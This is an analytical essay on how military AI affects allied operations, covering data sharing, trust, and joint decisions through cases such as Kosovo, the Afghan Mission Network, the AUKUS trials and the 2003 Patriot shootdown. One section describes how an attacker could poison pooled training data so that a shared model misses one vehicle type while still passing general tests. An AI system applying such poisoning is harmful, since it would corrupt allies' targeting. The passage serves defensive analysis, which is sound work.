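# Military AI in alliances: data sharing, trust and joint decisions

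## How allies fight together, and why Lin-Greenberg expected AI to make it harder

A multinational operation is one that the forces of two or more countries carry out together. The countries may belong to an alliance, such as NATO, or to a coalition. An alliance is a lasting partnership that usually rests on a treaty, while a coalition is a looser group formed for one operation. More than three dozen countries joined the "coalition of the willing" that the United States assembled for the Iraq War in 2003. Governments accept the difficulties of fighting alongside others because partners share the work and the cost, and because a war looks more legitimate when many countries take part.

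Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, to search drone video, identify targets, steer aircraft and plan operations. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that this would make multinational operations harder for the forces in the field and for the governments that must agree on what those forces do. He expected AI to worsen difficulties that allies already faced.

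### What a multinational operation needs

Forces from different countries need interoperability, the ability to exchange information and operate together. *Interoperability of Coalition Air Forces* (Larson, 2004), a summary of research at the US institute RAND, lists the usual impediments: different objectives and doctrine, incompatible communications, separate planning systems and dissimilar weapons. Small gaps can matter a good deal, as they did in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. Some allied aircraft lacked secure radios, so controllers had to send them orders unencrypted, and Serbian units listening in sometimes had time to hide.

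The partners also need to share intelligence, which each government does sparingly for fear of exposing its sources. They need a chain of command too, but a multinational commander never controls the forces as fully as a national one does. Each government can set its own rules of engagement, the orders governing when, how and against whom its force may use weapons. It can also impose national caveats, which limit what its forces may do in the operation. Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded the Kosovo campaign, later testified that a couple of times pilots had turned back mid-flight because a target had failed a legal check in their own country.

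The governments above the commanders share an enemy but answer to different voters. Scholars of alliance politics describe two fears among allies. One is abandonment, in which an ally does not come when the war starts. The other is entrapment, or "chain-ganging", in which an ally drags its partners into a war they do not want. A firm promise eases an ally's fear of abandonment but raises the promising state's risk of entrapment, because it ties that state more closely to the ally's quarrels. Scholars dispute how well founded these fears are. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 study by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann in which states failed to honour their alliance commitments about half the time, and he notes that other scholars, including Michael Beckley, think the danger of entanglement is overstated.

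### The six obstacles

Lin-Greenberg divides his argument between operations and decisions. He names three obstacles to operations:

- Unequal capability: some allies will have working military AI and others will not.
- Data sharing: AI systems need large amounts of data, often raw sensor data that governments are reluctant to hand over.
- Enemy interference: an enemy can corrupt the data that allies pool, or send their troops fake orders.

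Three more concern decisions on the use of force:

- Less time: AI speeds up combat, and allies take longer than a single state to agree on a response.
- Uncertainty about AI: users often cannot see how a system reached its output, and allies differ in how far they trust such systems.
- Enemy disinformation: faked recordings of leaders can feed the fears of abandonment and entrapment.

Lin-Greenberg uses the word "alliance" for every kind of partnership, but he expects these problems to be worse in loose coalitions. Treaties create obligations and a degree of trust, and standing alliances have committees, common procedures and joint exercises that an ad hoc group lacks. This argument is persuasive for data sharing but less so for speed. NATO is a highly formal alliance, but in the first weeks of the Kosovo air campaign each of its 19 governments could review and veto individual targets. In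 the RAND study *Operation Allied Force*, Peters, Johnson and colleagues (2001) concluded that the need for consensus had made the campaign slow. They suggested that in future the United States might prefer to build agreement around more vigorous action, even if some allies then stayed out. A coalition of like-minded states might share less data than NATO and still decide faster. Lin-Greenberg does not compare the two kinds of partnership case by case, so his expectation remains a plausible guess.

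### AI haves and have-nots

The obstacle of unequal capability arises because building military AI takes money, skilled people, a defence bureaucracy that can absorb new technology, and political support, and allies have these in very different amounts. Lin-Greenberg calls the resulting groups AI "haves" and "have-nots". He cites a 2019 index of governments' readiness to use AI, produced by the consultancy Oxford Insights with Canadian government support. The United States, Britain and Germany scored well, while Spain, Turkey and Montenegro scored lower. The index is a loose proxy for military capability, because it rates governments' general capacity to use AI and does not count what their armed forces have in service. Lin-Greenberg adds that many of NATO's poorer members were still spending their defence money on conventional forces and on replacing Cold War equipment.

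The effect of unequal AI adoption depends on how essential AI becomes. If it is one useful capability among many, allies that have it can specialise in it while others bring infantry, ships or bases. That would be ordinary burden-sharing, in which members divide an operation's costs, risks and tasks. But if forces cannot fight effectively without AI, allies that lack it can contribute less and those that have it must do more. Lin-Greenberg expects this to damage the alliance. Allies with AI may complain that their partners contribute too little, and the alliance may have too few usable forces for a large war.

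Lin-Greenberg cites the 1999 Kosovo campaign as a precedent. Many NATO members had few precision-guided munitions, which are bombs or missiles that steer themselves to their targets, or had not trained crews to use them. As a result, a small number of countries did the bombing. According to Peters and colleagues, thirteen countries sent aircraft, but the United States supplied 700 of the 1,055, along with more than 90 percent of the refuelling aircraft and all of the tactical jamming. Britain and France were the only other countries to deliver precision weapons, and most allies could not strike accurately at night or in bad weather.

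Kosovo is a sound precedent for a capability gap that shifts work onto the strongest ally, but a weaker one for harm to the alliance. NATO held together and got its terms. Because governments had approved so few targets, the United States could take over missions that an ally was unable to fly, with little effect on the campaign. Planners also found work for the less well-equipped air forces. Europeans flew most of the fighter patrols, which let more governments show that they were taking part in combat, even though the Yugoslav air force had ceased to matter after the first week. It is also unclear whether the United States or its European allies carried the heavier load. The Europeans committed about as large a share of their own aircraft as the United States did, and they provided the bases and, afterwards, most of the peacekeepers. Lin-Greenberg would reply that a larger war leaves less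 spare capacity, and he does say that burden-sharing might then be critical. The Kosovo campaign cannot show whether he is right about a larger war.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why the Allies Can't Keep Up* quotes the RAND report that Lin-Greenberg relies on for Kosovo. The report explained the gap between the allies by saying that European governments saw no serious military threat to themselves and planned for peace operations, so they bought fewer advanced weapons. On that account, the gap in 1999 was largely a matter of choice. An AI gap could have other causes, such as a shortage of engineers or domestic AI companies, which a government cannot fix just by changing its priorities. But software is cheap to copy, so an ally that could never afford a fleet of stealth bombers may be able to run a partner's target-recognition program, provided the partner agrees and the ally has suitable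 computers and data.

### Public opposition to autonomous weapons

A rich country can also lack military AI because its voters oppose it. Lin-Greenberg cites a poll on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In it, 74 percent of respondents in South Korea and 72 percent in Germany opposed these weapons, compared with 52 percent in the United States. South Korea and Germany together hosted more than 60,000 American troops, and he suggests that their governments might refuse to let an ally use AI-enabled lethal weapons from their territory, which would in effect place a caveat on another country's forces. Engineers may object as well. In 2018 Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, after employees protested.

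The figures come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019), an online survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018, including 501 South Koreans, 1,002 Germans and 1,000 Americans. A gap of 20 points or more between allies is far too large to be sampling noise. The framing calls for some caution, though, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll, and the question began by mentioning a United Nations review of the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications". Among Americans, 24 percent supported the weapons and about as many were unsure.

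Ipsos repeated the poll in December 2020, after Lin-Greenberg's article appeared. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*, opposition was 65 percent in South Korea, 68 percent in Germany and 55 percent in the United States. The gap between South Korea and the United States had shrunk from 22 points to 10, mostly because opposition fell in South Korea. The changes in Germany and the United States are small enough to be due to chance.

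A more serious problem is that the question concerned one rare use of AI. Lin-Greenberg concedes that autonomous weapons and AI are distinct, but defends the figures because the public often conflates them. Newer evidence suggests that people do tell them apart, at least at the lethal extreme. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including Germany and the United States but not South Korea, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Support for the six uses of military AI they described fell as lethality and automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The other uses did not meet comparable resistance, and the researchers call public opinion "conditionally permissive". In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. That fits earlier work by Michael Horowitz, which Lin-Greenberg mentions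 in a note, suggesting that opposition to autonomous weapons softens when a rival acquires them.

So German opinion might well keep an ally's fully autonomous weapons off German soil. It is much weaker evidence that Germany would reject AI that sorts intelligence or plans supply routes, and Lin-Greenberg himself says that such mundane tasks make up most of military AI. His point about the developers has held up better. Jungherr and colleagues describe a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and this time the company itself, rather than protesting employees, sought to restrict military uses of its systems.

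### Uneven adoption in 2026

Six years on, the inequality that Lin-Greenberg described is clear. In a brief for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a research institute in Tallinn, Helena Eglit and two colleagues (2026) call the adoption of military AI across European NATO countries "uneven" and describe the United States as dominant in both military use and the AI industry. An earlier ICDS brief, *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), warns that Europe as a whole risks falling behind. Britain is still trying to stay among the haves. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call military AI a priority for the country and say that the new government has raised Britain's ambitions further.

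National scores don't show all of the unevenness. According to *NATO's digital arsenal*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the army, navy and air force in many EU countries each run a different command-and-control system, the software with which commanders follow a battle and direct their forces. These systems have limited ability to exchange data. A Romanian commander said that NATO's own organisation also trails some members in cloud technology, the remote computing on which many AI systems run (Hill, 2026, *Nato struggle to keep up with allies' cloud adoption*).

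All this confirms the premise of Lin-Greenberg's argument. Confirming the conclusion would take evidence of an operation to which some allies contributed less because they lacked AI, or of a dispute between governments over that shortfall. Lin-Greenberg imagined that allies with AI would resent those without it for contributing too little, but the loudest complaint in the European debate of 2026 comes from analysts worried about the terms on which the leading AI power will share. ICDS wants European allies to be able to use military AI without the United States, and ECFR gives a concrete reason. When Britain and France sent Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles to Ukraine, Kyiv could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules and Washington had to approve. An ally that copies a partner's software may therefore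 close the capability gap but still need the partner's permission to use it.

AI may also narrow the gap between large and small allies. ECFR cites Delta, a Ukrainian command-and-control system that connects sensors, weapons and units from every branch of the armed forces, regardless of manufacturer. By combining data from many cheap sensors, Ukraine gets a picture of the battlefield that once required satellites and fleets of specialised aircraft. *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports on a December 2025 panel at which Airis Rikveilis, national security adviser to Latvia's prime minister, said that modern technology can give small states "asymmetric advantages" and so strengthen a whole coalition. NATO maintains some 2,000 standards so that its members' equipment and procedures fit together. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO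 official, suggested that AI could eventually translate between different national standards, reducing the need to impose a common one.

The Ukrainian example is stronger evidence than the panel, whose speakers were mostly describing what AI could do. It shows that a country far poorer than the United States can become one of the AI "haves", but not that small allies in general will. Ukraine built its system under the pressure of a full-scale war, for one country's forces under one government, whereas an alliance has to connect the systems of many. ECFR accepts this and says a pan-European version cannot work until countries and services remove the barriers between them. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO's members promised to make their new drones, cloud systems and AI models interoperable, but that difficult work still had to be done.

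Lin-Greenberg's divide between AI haves and have-nots does not have to follow country size. He recalls that Estonia, a minor military power, gained a leading role in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine through its expertise, and he expects countries that master AI early to gain similar influence.

### What kind of evidence the article offers

Lin-Greenberg uses theories of alliance politics to predict how AI will affect allies, and illustrates his reasoning with history and news about emerging technology. He does not test any hypotheses, and calls the article a first step and a framework for later testing. When he wrote it, there was hardly any record of allies using AI together in combat, so he could not have done much else. A historical analogy can show that a mechanism has operated before, as the Kosovo air war does for unequal capability, but it cannot show that AI will trigger the same mechanism,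 or how strongly. Lin-Greenberg also draws his remedies from past cases in which allies coped with new technology and shorter warning times, so his history supports both the worry and the reassurance.

The claim that AI "magnifies" old difficulties is especially hard to check because it implies a comparison with the same operation without AI. Kunertova (2026) takes a similar view in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, arguing that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. Her agreement makes the claim more credible but does not provide that comparison.

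Lin-Greenberg closes with questions for future research. Do national security officials trust information from an AI system more or less than the same information from another source, and under what conditions? Are military leaders from some countries more willing than others to rely on it, and why? When sharing data, do the people who make alliance decisions trust formal agreements or technical safeguards more? He proposes experiments with such officials and case studies based on interviews with senior policymakers. He also asks whether faster, AI-enabled warfare makes it easier or harder to deter rivals and reassure allies.

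## Sharing data: two national AI models and one NATO commander

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, described a problem that illustrates Lin-Greenberg's worry about shared data. He was speaking at a conference in Colorado on geospatial intelligence, which draws on satellite images, maps and other location data. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, he imagined two NATO members that have each trained an AI model to read satellite images, using their own images, labelling conventions and priorities. Each sends a report to the same NATO commander, and the reports contradict each other. Lynch asked which one the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence.

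The scenario is hypothetical, and commanders received conflicting intelligence long before AI. When two human analysts disagree, the commander can ask them to explain their reasoning. Most image-recognition models don't provide usable reasons, so the commander has to judge their answers by the models' past performance.

### What the second answer is worth

In a hypothetical example, a NATO commander needs to know whether a site holds a mobile missile launcher, and 10% of similar sites do. Country A's model flags 90% of sites with a launcher and 5% of sites without one. It flags this site, but Country B's model does not.

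In a hypothetical set of 20,000 such sites, 2,000 hold a launcher and 18,000 do not. A's model flags 1,800 of the sites with launchers and 900 of the empty ones. So 1,800 of its 2,700 alarms are correct, and given only A's report, a flagged site has a 67% chance of holding a launcher.

How far B's answer should lower that figure depends on how good B's model is. If it detects 95% of launchers and gives false alarms at 5% of sites without one, it will miss only 90 of the 1,800 launchers that A found and correctly reject 855 of A's 900 false alarms. The two models will then disagree about 945 sites, and the chance of a launcher at any one of them is about 10%, roughly what it was before either model's answer. But B's model may have been trained on few launchers of this type and detect only half of them. With the same false alarm rate, it will miss 900 of A's 1,800, and the chance is 51%.

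| Country B's model | Launchers flagged by A only | Empty sites flagged by A only | Chance of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, errors independent of A's | 90 | 855 | 10% |
| Detects 50%, errors independent of A's | 900 | 855 | 51% |
| Detects 95%, repeats 800 of A's false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The same pair of reports can therefore mean that the launcher is probably absent or that it is about as likely to be present as absent. The commander needs B's test record as well as its answer, and the record has to cover this type of launcher in this type of terrain, because a model with a good overall score could still perform very poorly on a rare target.

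The first two rows of the table assume that the models' errors are independent, meaning that among sites of the same kind, a mistake by A's model makes a mistake by B's no more likely. Shared training data would break that assumption. Suppose both countries bought images from a company that had labelled fuel tankers as launchers. Both models would then tend to flag tankers. If B's model repeated 800 of A's 900 false alarms, it would correctly reject only the other 100, and the chance of a launcher at a site that A's model flagged and B's rejected would be 47% instead of 10%.

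Shared errors can do even more harm when the models agree, because the agreement can look more reassuring than it is. If two independent models, each with A's record, both flagged the site, the chance that it held a launcher would be 97%. If the second model just copied the first one's answers, the chance would still be 67%.

The two reports can also conflict even when both models work as designed. One country may label any launch vehicle a launcher, while the other reserves the word for a vehicle carrying a missile. Models also commonly give a score, and each country chooses how high the score must be before it reports a detection. Lynch therefore called for agreed standards on how countries train and document their models, how they attribute the results, and how much confidence a given use requires.

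Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) describes Lynch as calling for one common AI model across NATO. In the longer quotation in Breaking Defense, he asks for common documentation of models and common interfaces, which is a better idea. A single model would end the contradictions, but the commander would no longer have a second opinion to show that the first might be wrong.

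### Why allies withhold the evidence

Each country could help settle the matter by sharing its images, training data and test results. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* explains why governments hesitate to do this. They often share only finished intelligence, which is a written assessment that generally omits technical details about the source. Military AI may need much more data, in raw form. A raw image file can show how strongly an object reflects light at different wavelengths (its spectral signature), and a raw radar intercept includes the characteristics of the signal. With enough of this data, an outsider could work out what a country's sensors can and cannot detect.

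A test record is much smaller than an image archive, but it can be just as sensitive. If B's record shows that its model misses half the launchers of one type, an enemy who obtains it knows which type to use. B therefore has good reason to withhold the miss rate, even though the commander needs it.

Governments also worry about what recipients will do with shared intelligence. During the Vietnam War, American officials feared that communist sympathisers in South Vietnam's forces would pass intelligence to the enemy, and that the intelligence would reveal American plans at odds with the South Vietnamese government's priorities. More recently, Lin-Greenberg writes, Turkey may have used intelligence that allies shared for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

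Even governments that are willing to share data face tedious work. The US military alone keeps drone video on several networks and in different formats, and contractors regard much of the data from the sensors they build as their own property. An ally must find the data, get permission from any contractor that claims to own it, move the files off a classified national network and convert them. In November 2025, Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said that members already had enough sensors to track many air threats but could not exploit them because the data sat in incompatible systems (Sherman 2025, *NATO official*). A study of air and space operations by NATO's lessons-learned centre, JALLC (2025), also listed national caveats and a lack of standardisation among the obstacles to sharing information.

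The rules on classified information leave control with whoever produced it. The UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), which covers material from NATO and other governments, says that only the originator can decide whether a classification marking is still valid, so a holder who thinks a marking is wrong has to ask the originator. The originator is always a government or an international organisation, never a contractor. This rule is harder to apply to a model trained on images from ten countries, each of which might claim a say in who receives it, than to a document with a marking on every page.

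Lynch said that NATO must combine intelligence across 32 national classification systems, and that commercial data enters mostly through "exceptions and workarounds". Sharing data with countries outside the alliance requires further agreements. NATO concluded one with Moldova in November to set up a framework for protecting the classified information they exchange (NATO, 2026).

NATO has removed some of the technical barriers. In September 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for all members, as Tucker (2026) reported in *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*. But the allies disagree on how much national control a cloud service should allow. According to RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*, some care most about where the data is stored, while others care about who holds the encryption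 keys or whose law applies. Members are also not obliged to put their data in an approved cloud.

### How poisoned data spreads

Pooling data creates a risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts an AI system's training data so that the system makes errors. An image classifier learns to recognise missile sites from labelled pictures, so an attacker who gets into the archive can add fake pictures or change the labels. Lin-Greenberg cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned a road-sign classifier so that it mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs. A poisoned military model might overlook launchers or identify a civilian building as a military one.

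Alliances are especially vulnerable to data tampering because some members protect their networks less well than others. Suppose ten countries pool their images to train one model, which all ten then use. If an attacker corrupts images in the worst-defended archive, the trained model carries the resulting flaw to the nine countries that kept their own data safe. A careful attacker would tamper only with images of one vehicle type, so that the model still did well on a general test. The attacker could also corrupt the images that an ally feeds into the working system after training.

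The usual argument for pooling data is that models tend to become more accurate with more of it. But separate models offer some protection against poisoning, because a country with clean data may get a different answer. In Lynch's scenario, the contradiction between the two models could be the first sign that someone has tampered with an archive, and a commander who dismissed the less familiar model would miss it. The likelihood of such an attack is uncertain, since Lin-Greenberg's evidence is the laboratory experiment and he cites no poisoning of a military system.

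### Agreements and common standards

Lin-Greenberg's first remedy is a formal agreement that defines what each partner will share. His best precedent is the 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and electronic emissions. The two countries promised to give each other raw intercepts as well as finished reports, "continuously, currently, and without request". A technical appendix covered equipment, decryption and translation. The Five Eyes partnership, which also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has kept such agreements ever since.

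So governments can share raw intelligence for decades, but it is much less clear that all of NATO's 32 members can. A government that fears a leak can stop sending data even if it has signed an agreement, and Lin-Greenberg considers this risk greater in large alliances. He suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as the 2019 AI partnership between the United States and Singapore, which concentrates on humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. That might build good habits, but governments are less anxious to protect images of flooded villages than some other images.

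Common standards would require members to share less. B could keep its images private but define "launcher" as A does, and attach to each report a description of its model, its reporting threshold and its results on that type of target. The commander could then do the calculation above. NATO standards already cover matters such as air defence and data formats. In its revised AI strategy, NATO plans an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, its programme for new defence technology. One of these centres could run both models on the same hidden set of images and give commanders the results. Members would still have to supply realistic images and submit their models.

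Standards also have to keep up with models that change quickly. A model retrained every month would need a new test record every month. George Cushman, an American officer at NATO's transformation command, complained in December 2025 that soldiers may receive a system five or six years after it was planned, when it is out of date and incompatible with their existing systems (Park 2025, *NATO Needs to Speak One Data Language*).

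### Computing on secret data

Lin-Greenberg's technical remedy is secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In a simple example of how it can work, countries A, B and C have each privately scored a site from 0 to 10 for signs of a launcher. Their scores are 7, 2 and 6, and they want to know only the total. They agree to keep just the last two digits of every sum, so that 107 counts as 7.

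1. Each country splits its score into three numbers. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that they add up to the score. A splits its 7 into 52, 31 and 24, which make 107.
2. Each country keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each country adds the three numbers it now holds and announces the sum.
4. Anyone can add the three announced sums to get the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
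|---|---|---|---|
| A's score (7) | 52 | 31 | 24 |
| B's score (2) | 15 | 68 | 19 |
| C's score (6) | 80 | 9 | 17 |
| Announced sum | 47 | 8 | 60 |

The announced sums add up to 115, which counts as 15, the correct total. B has seen only one of A's three numbers, 31, and that number would fit any score A might have had. An AI model also needs multiplications and comparisons. Cryptographers can do these on split numbers too, but the extra messages make the computation much slower than an ordinary one.

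Analysts already use the method on medical and financial records. Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies could feed sensitive images into a similar system at an alliance intelligence centre, which would return likely targets without revealing the details of any country's images. That would at least partly address the fear of exposing sources and sensors. But the result can still reveal some information. If only A and B took part, A could subtract its own score from the total and learn B's.

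The method does not show that the inputs are sound. If poisoned data leads B to enter 9 instead of 2, the cryptography still works correctly, but the total comes out as 22, and A and C cannot inspect B's images to find the error. Extra checks can prove that B's score lies between 0 and 10, but not that it is right. The countries must also agree on labels and formats beforehand, so the method cannot replace common standards.

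It might be more useful for producing B's missing test record. B could enter its model and A could enter a set of labelled images, and the computation would reveal only how many launchers the model found and how many false alarms it gave. Neither country would hand over its archive. The result would be only as good as A's images, and B would still have to let its allies learn its detection rate. Lin-Greenberg does not discuss this use, and he cites no military trial of the use he proposes.

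### The Afghan Mission Network

Lin-Greenberg cites the Afghan Mission Network, the computer system that linked the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, as a case in which a large coalition did overcome barriers to sharing. According to *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (2014), by Chad Serena and four colleagues at RAND, the force's regional commands and their partners had been using four main networks, which fragmented command. Participants at a 2008 conference in Qatar proposed a common one. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the force in 2009, ordered its members to share information on a single network, and by 2011, 48 countries were on it.

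Earlier efforts relied on filters between the networks to check what passed through. The filters worked on data in a fixed format but handled ordinary Word and PDF files badly, and these files held much of the officers' most informative material. The new design linked the national systems at one shared level of secrecy. This required governments to relax some security rules, a change the RAND researchers describe as a move from "need to know" to "need to share".

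The network began with chat, email, telephone calls, web browsing and video conferences, and later added incident reports and the positions of friendly forces. People wrote or selected much of what it carried. Each government could still keep its most sensitive material elsewhere, and many did. NATO's command-and-control centre of excellence, C2COE, found that national systems, mostly for intelligence, still hampered sharing to some degree, although the force's commander had repeatedly said he wanted everyone to use only the common network. Intelligence is also where the raw data for a model like A's or B's would come from.

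Sharing a model is also harder than sharing an email, because a model can arrive intact, run perfectly on the recipient's computers and still fail on a target that was rare in its training data. An officer can read an email that arrives intact and question its sender. Lin-Greenberg himself says that building a shared network is a very different task from building AI that works across allied forces.

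The network came into operation only in 2010, nine years into the war, after heavy operational pressure and with the help of trust built over long working relationships. In a short war, allies would need to have such arrangements in place before the fighting began.

### The AUKUS trial

Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence partnership, exchanged AI models in a field trial in April 2023. More than 70 military personnel, civilians and contractors from the three countries took part in the trial, the partnership's first for AI, on Salisbury Plain in England. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) reports that the teams jointly developed and tested machine-learning models to detect and track military targets, then flew them on different countries' drones, including the British Ghost and the Australian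 CT220. The teams retrained models in flight, added new targets and shared the updated models among the three countries. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) confirms the retraining and the exchange, and describes both as world firsts.

The trial is good evidence that close allies can run a model on each other's aircraft and update it quickly, but it is weak evidence on Lynch's problem. Neither government's account gives detection or false-alarm rates, or mentions contradictory models or poisoned data. The partners built their models together, whereas Lynch's two countries had trained theirs separately. The partners also had access to the target vehicles, and pictures of a hired military vehicle on Salisbury Plain reveal little about any country's spy satellites. Rapid sharing helps only if the update is sound, because a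 poisoned update would reach all three forces just as quickly.

Later work went further in some respects. In December 2023, the UK Government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* announced that British algorithms had processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. At an American-hosted exercise in 2024, drones from all three countries flew together while a joint team retrained their AI and human operators located and attacked ground targets, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. According to the UK Government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, a further trial in Australia aimed to find and fix vulnerabilities in robotic vehicles and their sensors, which is a different task from finding corrupted images in an ally's training data.

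## Trust and time: the 2003 Patriot shootdown and NATO's AI command software

The commander in Lynch's example at least has a reason to check, because the two reports contradict each other. Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, an American air-defence crew in Kuwait had only one computer's answer and about a minute to act on it. They fired a missile and killed the two airmen in a British Tornado.

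Their weapon was a Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It followed rules that people had programmed and did not use machine learning, so modern AI did not cause the accident. Lin-Greenberg does not use the case, but it shows an error by one country's automated system harming an ally, and an official inquiry traced how it happened.

### The Patriot shootdown

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq, and it had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer identified hostile missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, and the descending Tornado fitted the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes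 in on radar signals. The symbol on the crew's screen indicated that one was coming straight at them.

"Identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment should have corrected the mistake. A battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The coalition used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. A power failure might also have disabled Mode 1, but the inquiry judged that the missing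 codes made the accident more likely.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a wider picture of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

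No single cause was to blame, as the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament. The crew obeyed their rules of engagement, but the inquiry found that the rules did not do enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misidentified as a missile. It also found the computer's criteria far too broad, since they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. Crews likewise trained against generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms. Planners had set the return routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were, and the aircrew's instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

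An American aircraft with a failed IFF could also have been shot down. Several of the failures were as much between the air and land forces, which had headquarters in different countries, as between Britain and the United States. The national boundary mattered most after the shootdown. Britain could order changes to its own aircraft, and the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. For the Patriot, the published recommendations were only to send the Americans the full report and have British liaison officers follow up on what they did.

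The inquiry could identify what was wrong with the Patriot's computer because people had written down its criteria for classifying a target as a missile. A neural network has no written criteria to tighten, so if one mistook a Tornado for a missile, investigators would have to work out why from its behaviour, and the ally that owned it would have to retrain and retest it.

### How far allies trust the machine

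Lin-Greenberg worries that commanders may trust AI too little as well as too much. He notes that in 2019 the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command said he was not yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video. If one ally's commander will act on an AI alert and another insists that an analyst check it first, the two will struggle to agree on a strike before the target is gone.

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2018 Ipsos survey to show that allies differ in how much they trust AI. In Japan, 13% of respondents agreed with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence", compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. Among the NATO members that Lin-Greenberg lists, Canada had the lowest figure, 21%, and Turkey the highest. Respondents could also answer "neutral", so a low figure does not necessarily mean widespread distrust. The survey is also weak evidence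 about commanders, because it covered the public's views of AI in general, while an officer deciding whether to believe a particular system would have training, test results and perhaps experience of using it.

Experiments come closer to the decision the Patriot crew faced. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft with some features hidden and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave advice, which could be wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

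Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it and that more knowledge corrects this. Some changes were improvements, and among people who had done badly in practice, the share that were improvements rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which supports this conclusion. The researchers adjusted for differences between countries to find a general pattern, so the experiment offers little evidence on whether Japanese and American users would differ.

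*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group did so at nearly the same rate for both. That is encouraging for Lynch's proposal to attach a test record to each model, since the record helps only if officers pay attention to it.

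The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds, about as often as the public. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which cadets were right from the start and had nothing to change. It is based on 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice.

The cadets came from one academy in one country, and their comparison group had answered three years earlier. Testing Lin-Greenberg's claim would require comparing serving officers from several allies, which neither experiment did. Still, the results suggest that training can change how people use AI advice, and allies can train together more easily than they can change public opinion.

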